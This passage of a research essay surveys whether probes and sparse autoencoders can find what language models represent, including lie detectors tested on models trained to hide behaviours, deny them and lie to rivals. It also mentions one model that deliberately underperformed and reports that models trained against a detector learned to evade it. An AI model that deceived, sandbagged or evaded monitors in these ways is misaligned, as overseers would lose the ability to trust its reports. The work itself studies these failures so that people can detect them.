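A probe that only detects the final word "Yes" has p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question, so both terms are zero, although Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both. Subtracting the averages is meant to remove that feature. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question also gives a probe with zero loss. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0, and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. For example, if h is 1 when a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, the probe answers "Yes" to exactly those questions with an even number of letters.

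Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, under a symmetrical version of the loss, for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss as the original. These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. They therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

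They first asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews by the inserted word with 100% accuracy, but others did not, even though they differed only in their random starting values.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

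Some CCS probes followed Alice's opinion even when the question didn't state it. In another experiment, the model saw examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would give. The same probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task.

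Labelled probes worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the CCS objective did not favour them over a more prominent feature. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most and has no logical consistency constraint, made similar predictions to CCS. This suggests that the consistency term has little effect on what CCS finds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) develops a different normalisation because, even after researchers remove the difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, the next most prominent feature may not be the knowledge they want.

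We also can't be sure what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe that seemed to read Alice's opinion might only detect whether the final word matches the word used earlier for her opinion. The explanation that this probe failed because it read Alice's opinion instead of the truth is therefore open to the same doubt as a claim that a probe reads truth.

Burns suggested that a model may contain few enough truth-like features that people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs would all be roughly consistent under negation, and more elaborate consistency tests might not rule them out.

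### Labels and the word "not"

Labels help but don't remove the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as cities and animals, using three late layers of LLaMA 30b. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly without having trained on that subject. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was only 37% to 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

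A result below 50% means that the probes were often reversed, as if they detected whether the sentence would be true without the word "not". For affirmative sentences, this is the same as detecting truth. On plain sentences paired with their negations, CCS had an accuracy of only 50% to 57% despite a low loss. In the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting the averages should have hidden that difference.

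Later work suggests that the choice of layer explains some failures of this kind. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. Probes trained on simple facts scored about 0 on negated facts in layers 4 to 10, but generalised well in the middle layers.

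Comparisons of numbers show a similar pattern. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another did badly on statements that one is smaller. Their accuracy was 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one. A feature for "the first number is larger" would explain the 0.07, because it matches truth in the training statements and contradicts it in the test statements. Probes trained on both kinds of statement classified Spanish-to-English translations with an accuracy of 0.97 in both models. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, so the probes had learned something more general than phrasing.

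Levinstein and Herrmann also raised an objection that better layers and more negations would not resolve. A probe might detect "true and easily verified online", "true and socially acceptable to assert" or "believed by most Westerners" instead of "true". To rule out "true and verifiable", researchers would need a true statement that nobody can verify, which they couldn't label. CCS avoids labels but cannot exclude such properties. A probe could assign one text in a CCS pair the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, and the other the probability that it is false or not commonly believed. These probabilities add up to 1 for any sentence, as CCS requires.

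They also object that the model may not use the information a probe extracts. They compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing the uncle's advice, the investor can predict prices accurately, but the predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't act on them.

### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found better evidence for truth probes by training models to make predictable mistakes. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a false rule when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 22 + 59 = 81 and accepts 22 + 59 = 91. The researchers created 12 such tasks and trained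 eight base models on each, producing 96 quirky models.

The linear probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the right answer, so a probe could learn to track either one. Testing it on Bob's prompts shows which it learned, because a probe that tracks the output will repeat Bob's mistakes.

In the middle layers, most probes still gave the right answer for Bob. In later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead, so the researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on its training task as in its best layer. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of texts with opposite answers, which recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts.

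The researchers also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a case where people can label only easy questions and the model's answers to hard ones are unreliable. A probe that had learned Bob's answers would have an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them.

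CCS recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions. It should have had an advantage over labelled probes because it can also learn from questions that nobody can answer, but it recovered only 15% when they trained it on all the questions. Still, CCS rarely copied the model's output, so they thought its preference for context-independent features could be useful in a method with labels.

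These results suggest that probes don't always find look-alikes. Alice's prompts did not distinguish truth from output, yet probes in the middle layers usually found truth. But the tests compared only two possibilities, and the researchers knew both in advance. The models also learned to make mistakes in a short round of extra training, which may have left an existing representation of truth largely intact.

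### From prompted lies to trained ones

A more demanding test uses models that have learned to hide something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two were probes, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was another model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning written before an answer. When the researchers prompted 31 models to lie, all four tended to work better on more capable models.

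They then trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours. One, for example, treats every user as female. It uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. A model trained this way isn't necessarily lying, because it might have come to represent the false statement as true or learned to produce it by reflex. The researchers therefore checked that the models stated the opposite belief in their reasoning.

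On these models, the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought had median balanced accuracies of 0.50–0.65, down from 0.81–0.85. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so 0.50 is chance. The model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. They need some method of detecting lies to show that a model believes the opposite of its answer, so their tests can include only lies that are detectable somehow.

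A 2025 study of deception probes reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

Other detectors have done better on some trained behaviours. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained only on falsehoods about the context generalised to models' false claims about themselves. The probes detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, but scored only 0.63 on a model that deliberately underperformed in mathematics. Probes also have to beat simpler methods. Anthropic obtained an average AUROC of 0.82 just by asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false.

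Different kinds of lie may not share one representation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for each of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B also worked on the other four, but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes carried over between these categories better in models not yet trained to be assistants. That training seems to move sycophancy away from the direction the other kinds share. In the same paper, probes trained on all the categories together did well on all of them, so a common direction does exist.

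*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead with statements that were not false. A perfect truth probe would classify those statements correctly but miss the deception.

### Building data that separate truth from its look-alikes

When researchers suspect a particular look-alike, they can collect examples on which it differs from truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) does this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The true bit and the required answer always match for allies and always differ for rivals, so a probe trained on ally trials could have learned either. If that probe's AUROC for the true bit is a on rival trials, its AUROC for the required answer is exactly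 1 − a.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it lied to every rival. In the final layer, probes trained only on trials with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 when predicting the true bit in trials with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two quantities. Because the prompt states the bit, these probes may have detected a copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

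As with the quirky models, the results depended on the layer. In the models whose ally-only probes reversed in the final layer, the same kind of probe was perfect in earlier layers. The reversal could not be predicted from good results on allies. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfect on allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the approach to eight earlier probes. They had models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. Most of the probes seemed to work, but the persona's prompt preceded every false answer and the normal prompt preceded every true one. A probe could therefore have succeeded by recognising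 the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the persona's prompt, several probes did much worse.

To find out why, they built three more datasets, each of which separates truth from a suspected look-alike. In the first, the false answer is the more likely continuation. In the second, the false answer matches the persona's private belief. In the third, the false answer follows the instructions and the true answer doesn't. For example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the false answer is "[11]" while the true answer is "(13)". The table gives AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

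| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
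| Simple facts and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions the model is told to answer wrongly, so the false answer is both more likely and more compliant. Its perfect score on the likelihood and compliance tests is therefore expected. Its high score with the persona prompt is more informative, although that test also sets truth against likelihood and compliance.

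### Look-alikes nobody has thought of

Training data that separates truth from its look-alikes can also rule out a look-alike that nobody has named. A probe that gets every training example right can't be tracking a quantity that differs from truth on any of them. Von Klinski and colleagues added forced wrong answers to rule out likelihood and compliance, but their probe also scored higher than the simple-facts probe on persona belief (1.000 compared with 0.791). This is a reason to train on many kinds of examples, including kinds that don't correspond to any known failure.

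An unexplained failure can also show that a look-alike exists. In the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests in the table, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Something other than the three suspected look-alikes must have caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more are undiscovered, including some that could make their own probe fail. They could detect this look-alike before identifying it because they knew the right answers.

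That is not possible for a look-alike that matches truth on everything people can label. In nearly all these experiments, the correct answer is also what well-informed people believe. A probe that detected what well-informed people believe would have passed the tests with Alice and Bob. It would also have passed the tests with personas, because von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions on which the assistant's usual answer differed from the accepted one. Such a probe is close to ARC's human simulator.

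Researchers can test for something similar by withholding knowledge they have, as Mallen and colleagues did when they used labels only for easy questions. A probe that tracked the beliefs of a person who could answer only easy questions should have failed on the hard ones, but the best probes mostly didn't. This is some evidence that ordinary training leads to direct translation more often than ARC's worst case suggests, though drawing that conclusion requires extrapolating from questions that are hard for a small model to questions that are hard for everyone.

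Researchers can also look for cases where a probe may no longer be reliable, without guessing what it has learned. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from the usual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, though the detector was built without any examples from Bob. The detector did worse on the three tasks where the model's answers for Bob and Alice differed least, which suggests that it picked up the change in behaviour and not just the different name. Nobody has to imagine the look-alike in advance to use this method. But it can't supply the right answer, and it would miss a case where the probe is wrong and the activations look normal.

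## Separate representations of the same thing within one model

A probe that correctly reads a concept may still read only one of several versions of it. Suppose someone doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, and learns that the morning star has no moon. This person still can't say whether the evening star has one. New information about one concept doesn't change the other, so an observer could tell that this person has conceptual Doppelgängers, two internally separate concepts of one thing. Researchers can test language models similarly, by teaching a model a fact in one form and checking whether it can use the fact in another.

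### Facts that models recall in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, with the description always first for some facts and the name always first for others. For description-first facts, the model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For name-first facts, it produced the description from the name 50.0% of the time but never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers called this failure the *reversal curse*. It did not occur when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem lay in how models use facts stored during training.

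GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, and it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the names of those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. GPT-4 had supplied every pair in this second test, so it would have scored 100% if it could always reverse what it knew. This evidence is less direct, since the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 had trained on, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

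Part of the cause is that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). The sentence "A is B" therefore directly trains a model to predict B from A, but not A from B.

The reversal curse alone doesn't show that a model has Doppelgängers. A model that can answer in only one direction may have only one representation, just as someone who has only ever seen the morning star has only one concept of Venus. To find Doppelgängers, we need to test whether models that can answer in both directions use the same representation for both answers.

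Newer models can often answer in both directions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. To separate failures of recall from missing knowledge, the researchers looked at facts a model could reproduce when it saw the original passage up to the answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these for direct questions and 74% for reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2. These facts may appear in both orders in the training data, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for invented facts.

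On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better. Calderon and colleagues concluded that models do associate the two things in both directions but sometimes fail to recall the answer. But the models may have used only the direction they learned. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can start from Oasis and recall the Boardwalk. It could do something similar while reasoning, by listing bands and checking each one. Neither result therefore establishes that one representation works in both directions.

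Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse. They trained the models to fill in words hidden from sentences. The hidden words sometimes included the first name, so a model had to predict A from B. One model reads the words on both sides of a gap, and the other reads only from left to right. On facts about invented celebrities that the models had seen in just one order, they reached reverse accuracies of 86.4% and 45.0% respectively, while ordinary training left accuracy near zero. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy was 0%.

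Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations from which a model predicts B given A with those from which it predicts A given B. The two sets were far apart, but they could still be consistently related if the model reversed every fact by the same operation. To check, the researchers subtracted one set from the other and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between other pairs of facts. In left-to-right models, the classifier could not tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In the other models, it mostly confused a fact and its reverse with two facts about the same person. The researchers concluded that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

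That conclusion depends on a linear test, which could have missed a nonlinear relation. Some distance between the two sets of activations is also unsurprising, since they have to produce different answers. Changing one entry and checking whether the other changes would be a more convincing test. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) cites a study of this kind, in which researchers edited a fact in one direction and the models failed to update the reverse. This resembles the person who learns something about the morning star but doesn't apply it to the evening star.

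Wang and Sun suspect that the separation affects people and objects as well as facts. When a sentence begins with "Tom Smith", a model forms a representation of him in its lower layers as it processes the name. When "Tom Smith" is the answer, the representation appears in the upper layers, where the model prepares its output. If nothing connects the two representations, the model effectively has two separate concepts of Tom Smith, one for input and one for output.

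To test this idea, they first gave each person and relation a single symbol, so that the network didn't have to recognise or produce names. Standard transformers then learned to reverse new facts, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first) between 0.81 and 0.98. When each person had a two-part name instead, accuracy was 0.0%. A different design, which predicts the representation of the next concept instead of its name, recovered much of the ability. The experiments used synthetic facts, and the researchers had to specify where in the network the concepts were. The results support the explanation, but don't show that a large language model has two representations of every person it can name.

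### Checking an answer without working it out

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review described a finding by Anthropic that its model Claude uses different mechanisms for the fact that bananas are yellow and for the claim that "Bananas are yellow" is true. The first-hand account, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It covers how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The model says "yes", and it says "no" when "red" replaces "yellow" in the question.

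The researchers found no clear evidence that the model looked up the banana's colour and compared it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. The answer depended on *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. How strongly a head connects two positions depends on the features at those positions. Some heads, which the researchers called concordance heads, responded to "banana" together with "yellow" and promoted the answer "yes", while discordance heads responded to "banana" together with "red" and promoted "no". When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "yes" to "no".

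The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23. They combined features for numbers that are five apart with the 5 in the question. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum.

Kamath and colleagues did not trace how Haiku produces the word "yellow" when someone asks what colour bananas are, so they could not compare that mechanism with the one for checking. The two mechanisms may share the features for "banana" and "yellow". If so, the model would have two mechanisms that use the same concepts, and a monitor for those concepts would detect both.

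*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, between how models check arithmetic and how they compute it. Four small open models judged whether solutions to word problems were valid, with some solutions containing mistakes such as "5 + 8 = 16". The researchers then estimated which internal connections affected the judgement. Most of the checking took place in the middle layers, where certain attention heads compared the numbers in the text. The models worked out sums mainly in higher layers, so they were checking the solution before they had finished computing the answer.

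The researchers then added activations from the higher layers to the lower ones, which made the models much better at detecting mistakes. The checking mechanism could evidently use information about the correct sum, but normally didn't receive it in time. The person with the matrix program in Benson-Tilsen's essay has a similar problem.

These studies are evidence that empirical methods can find separate versions of the same knowledge. However, each began with a pair of tasks that seem to require the same knowledge, such as naming a parent and naming the child. The researchers would probably have missed a second version that served a purpose nobody tested. Researchers could look for such a version by removing the first and testing what the model can still do.

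### Removing a concept to see what remains

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers who have strong evidence that a concept is in one part of a model can sometimes change the model's knowledge of it by altering another part. If they could erase every trace of the concept from the first part, any remaining ability to use it would have to come from somewhere else, but it is hard to know whether every trace is gone.

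For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the smallest change to the activations (in mean squared distance) that gives them the same average in the "yes" and "no" cases. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its average output is then guaranteed to be the same in both cases.

This makes the activations useless for training a linear probe. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a range of outputs is at least as high as the loss at their average. A probe that always gives the average output therefore does at least as well as the original probe, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant answer.

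But the concept may survive in a nonlinear form. Suppose a new version of the toy vault network receives two inputs, d and q, where d is 1 if the diamond is on the pedestal and q is 1 if the lights are on. The network computes h1 = d and h2 = q, and sets h3 to 1 if exactly one of d and q is 1. All four combinations of d and q are equally common.

| d | q | h1 before erasure | h1 after erasure | h2 | h3 | Distance between h2 and h3 |
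|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages of h2 and h3 are 0.5 whether the diamond is there or not, so LEACE doesn't change them. It sets h1 to 0.5 in every row, and a newly trained linear probe then gets its lowest loss by assigning a probability of 50% to every case. Linear rules can still be more accurate than chance, since one that answers "yes" whenever h2 + h3 is at least 1 gets three of the four rows right. But the distance between h2 and h3 still equals d in every row. The next layer needs only two ReLU neurons to compute it, and if the network predicts the reading of the scale from that distance, the prediction will be as good as before.

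A researcher who relied only on linear probes would conclude that the network no longer represents the diamond, but also checking the scale prediction would reveal that it still does. Applying LEACE again in the next layer would remove the rebuilt copy, but if h2 and h3 also pass through that layer unchanged, a later layer can rebuild it again.

An ability may also survive because the rest of the network compensates for the removal. Researchers call this self-repair, or the *Hydra effect*. Kamath and colleagues suspected it in Haiku, which normally adds "Sally" when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". To prevent this, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads. They thought that when some heads stopped attending to the name, others in later layers began to do so. As evidence, they found that intervening on fewer than half as many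 heads was enough when they held the attention of all the others fixed.

If an ability survives when a head is removed but disappears when the other heads are also held fixed so they can't compensate, a backup probably took over. If the ability survives even then, something else was probably already contributing before the removal. Backups are particularly easy to overlook because they may do nothing until the main version is gone. But a backup isn't necessarily a second concept, since a backup head may only move the same information by another route.

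Losing an ability does not prove that the model had only one representation of it either. Suppose two representations each add 0.6 to the score for an answer, and the model gives that answer only if the score is at least 1. Removing either one leaves 0.6, so the model loses the ability. A researcher who removed only one would think it was the only representation. Language models seem to recall some facts this way, by adding several independent contributions that may each be too weak alone.

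### Searching for shared information

Benson-Tilsen expected that searching for anything that shares a lot of information with a known concept would find exact copies but miss subtler ones. In the vault network, such a search can miss even a complete copy.

Since the diamond is on the pedestal half the time, learning d provides one bit of information. Before erasure, h1 provides that whole bit. h2 alone provides none, because d is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the lights are on or off, and h3 alone also provides none. Together, h2 and h3 determine d. A search through individual activations would find h1 but miss this second copy. Testing every pair would find it, but a layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion groups of three. This kind of search could not feasibly find a Doppelgänger spread across hundreds of activations.

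A search that instead measured how much information a whole layer shares with the concept would report copies almost everywhere, because a layer that preserves its input contains information about everything that can be computed from that input, including things the network never uses. One could limit how complex the readout may be, as with probes, but that could exclude a real copy.

It is also hard to tell that two concepts represent the same thing when a mind uses them in different situations. Imagine a model with one feature for the morning star, active on 10% of its inputs, and another for the evening star, active on a different 10%. Knowing whether one feature is active provides only about 0.016 bits about the other, out of a possible 0.47. Even that information comes only from the two never being active together, which is not evidence that they represent the same planet. The forward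 and reverse facts that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied present a similar problem, because the two kinds of question put the model in different states at different times.

Benson-Tilsen wrote about logical information, which may be broader than these statistics. Someone who knows the orbit of Venus can use sightings of the morning star to deduce where the evening star will appear. But a search that relied on such deductions would need a theory relating the two, and anyone with that theory would already know they are the same planet.

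Benson-Tilsen predicts that penalising a thought produces Doppelgängers. Experiments give this some support, because models trained against a detector learned to evade it. However, evasion alone does not show that a model has formed a second concept.

The test with Venus's moon has an advantage over these searches because researchers can use it before they have any idea where a second representation might be. For example, they could change a model's representation of a cup's weight and see whether both its descriptions of the cup and its plans for lifting it change. If only the descriptions change, something else must be guiding the plans. But researchers will discover this only if they think to check the plans.

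## Sparse autoencoders and the attempt to list a model's features

Benson-Tilsen mainly objects to empirical methods because a researcher has to think of a concept before looking for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to answer this objection, because researchers interpret an SAE's features only after training it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers hope to use SAEs to list every feature in a model, which might let them check, for example, that the model will never lie. A complete list would also contain any second versions of known concepts and any concepts that people lack.

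### How an SAE divides up activations

An SAE has an encoder, which takes a layer's activations x and computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from those values:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The Ws are tables of weights and the bs are constants, and training adjusts all of them. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. In the traditional design, training minimises

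‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes training toward using fewer features at once. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the values of f smaller.

The list has many more features than the layer has activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 activations. Researchers use such long lists because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than it has activations by giving them overlapping directions, as long as only a few are active at a time.

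The penalty can lead to a list that rebuilds the activations perfectly but divides them oddly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example among words that start with S. In a simplified version, a model has two activations. The first is 1 if a word starts with S, and the second is 1 if the word is "short". List A has one direction for each concept, (1, 0) and (0, 1). List B has (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). With λ = 0.1, the penalties are as follows.

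| Word | Activations | Features in list A | Penalty for A | Features in list B | Penalty for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| sun | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.10 | 1, 0 | 0.10 |
| short | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0, 1.41 | 0.14 |

Both lists rebuild every row exactly. For "short", list B gets (1, 1) by multiplying (0.71, 0.71) by 1.41. An encoder can produce list B's feature values with f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and f₂ = ReLU(1.41x₂). List B has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Its first feature is active on every word that starts with S except "short", and its second feature merges "is the word 'short'" with "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*. In a toy experiment with four features, their SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

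If "short" were the only S word in the data, the activations would always be (0, 0) or (1, 1). A single feature would be enough, and the data would contain no evidence of two concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions. So look-alikes remain a problem even though nobody has to choose a concept in advance. If a concept and its look-alike agree on all the data, training does not favor giving them separate features in the SAE.

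The penalty can also favour combinations of unrelated concepts, such as "diamond and picture together" in the toy vault network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A list could have six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active for each object. A longer list could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active for each object.

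### Naming the features

Training produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do this. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) present language models as a way around the fixed list of concepts that probes require, since a language model can suggest any description, such as "legal clauses". But they also note that language models often give overly broad descriptions, and that the choice of texts limits the possible descriptions. In addition, a short description in English works best for a concept that English speakers already have.

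Researchers test a label by asking a language model to use it to predict when the feature will be active. Early results for single neurons were poor. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and according to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1. SAE features do better. Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model a feature's label and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. For one SAE design, the model classified an average of 90% of the passages correctly.

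A wrong label can still score well. In the example with list B, "starts with S" would score very well for the first feature, because hardly any test passages would contain "short". Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may reflect the predicting model's own skill at finding patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the features that best predicted various known concepts, and found that some had incorrect labels and others seemed unrelated to the concepts they predicted.

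A feature that represents an unfamiliar concept will probably get a vague label and a low score, just as a meaningless mixture would, because nobody has a word for what its activating texts have in common. Researchers who select features with good labels will then leave it out. Researchers also use these scores to compare SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports little difference between three designs in human ratings and label tests. If one design had found more unfamiliar concepts than the others, it would have looked worse by this measure.

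### Plausible labels from random networks

A feature with a good label may also have little to do with what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and tested whether a language model could use the labels to recognise the words that activated each feature. In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, though the gap was clearer in the smallest models.

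Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a word got new random input values every time it appeared. Label scores then fell nearly to chance, which suggests that the plausible labels for random networks come from information already in the inputs. A random network normally receives the same input values each time "dog" appears, so its activations carry information about that word, and an SAE can find a feature for it. Features in the random networks tended to be active on just one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks were active on a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The SAEs had therefore found something that training added, but the label scores didn't show it.

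Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may describe the random networks correctly, since these networks preserve patterns in their input. If so, the mistake would be to treat a good label as evidence that the network has learned a concept.

Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they let each feature's direction move only a little from its random starting point. They ran the usual tests, including one that measures whether changing features can edit a single fact. For example, a successful edit might make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on this test, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. On the test of labels, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90.

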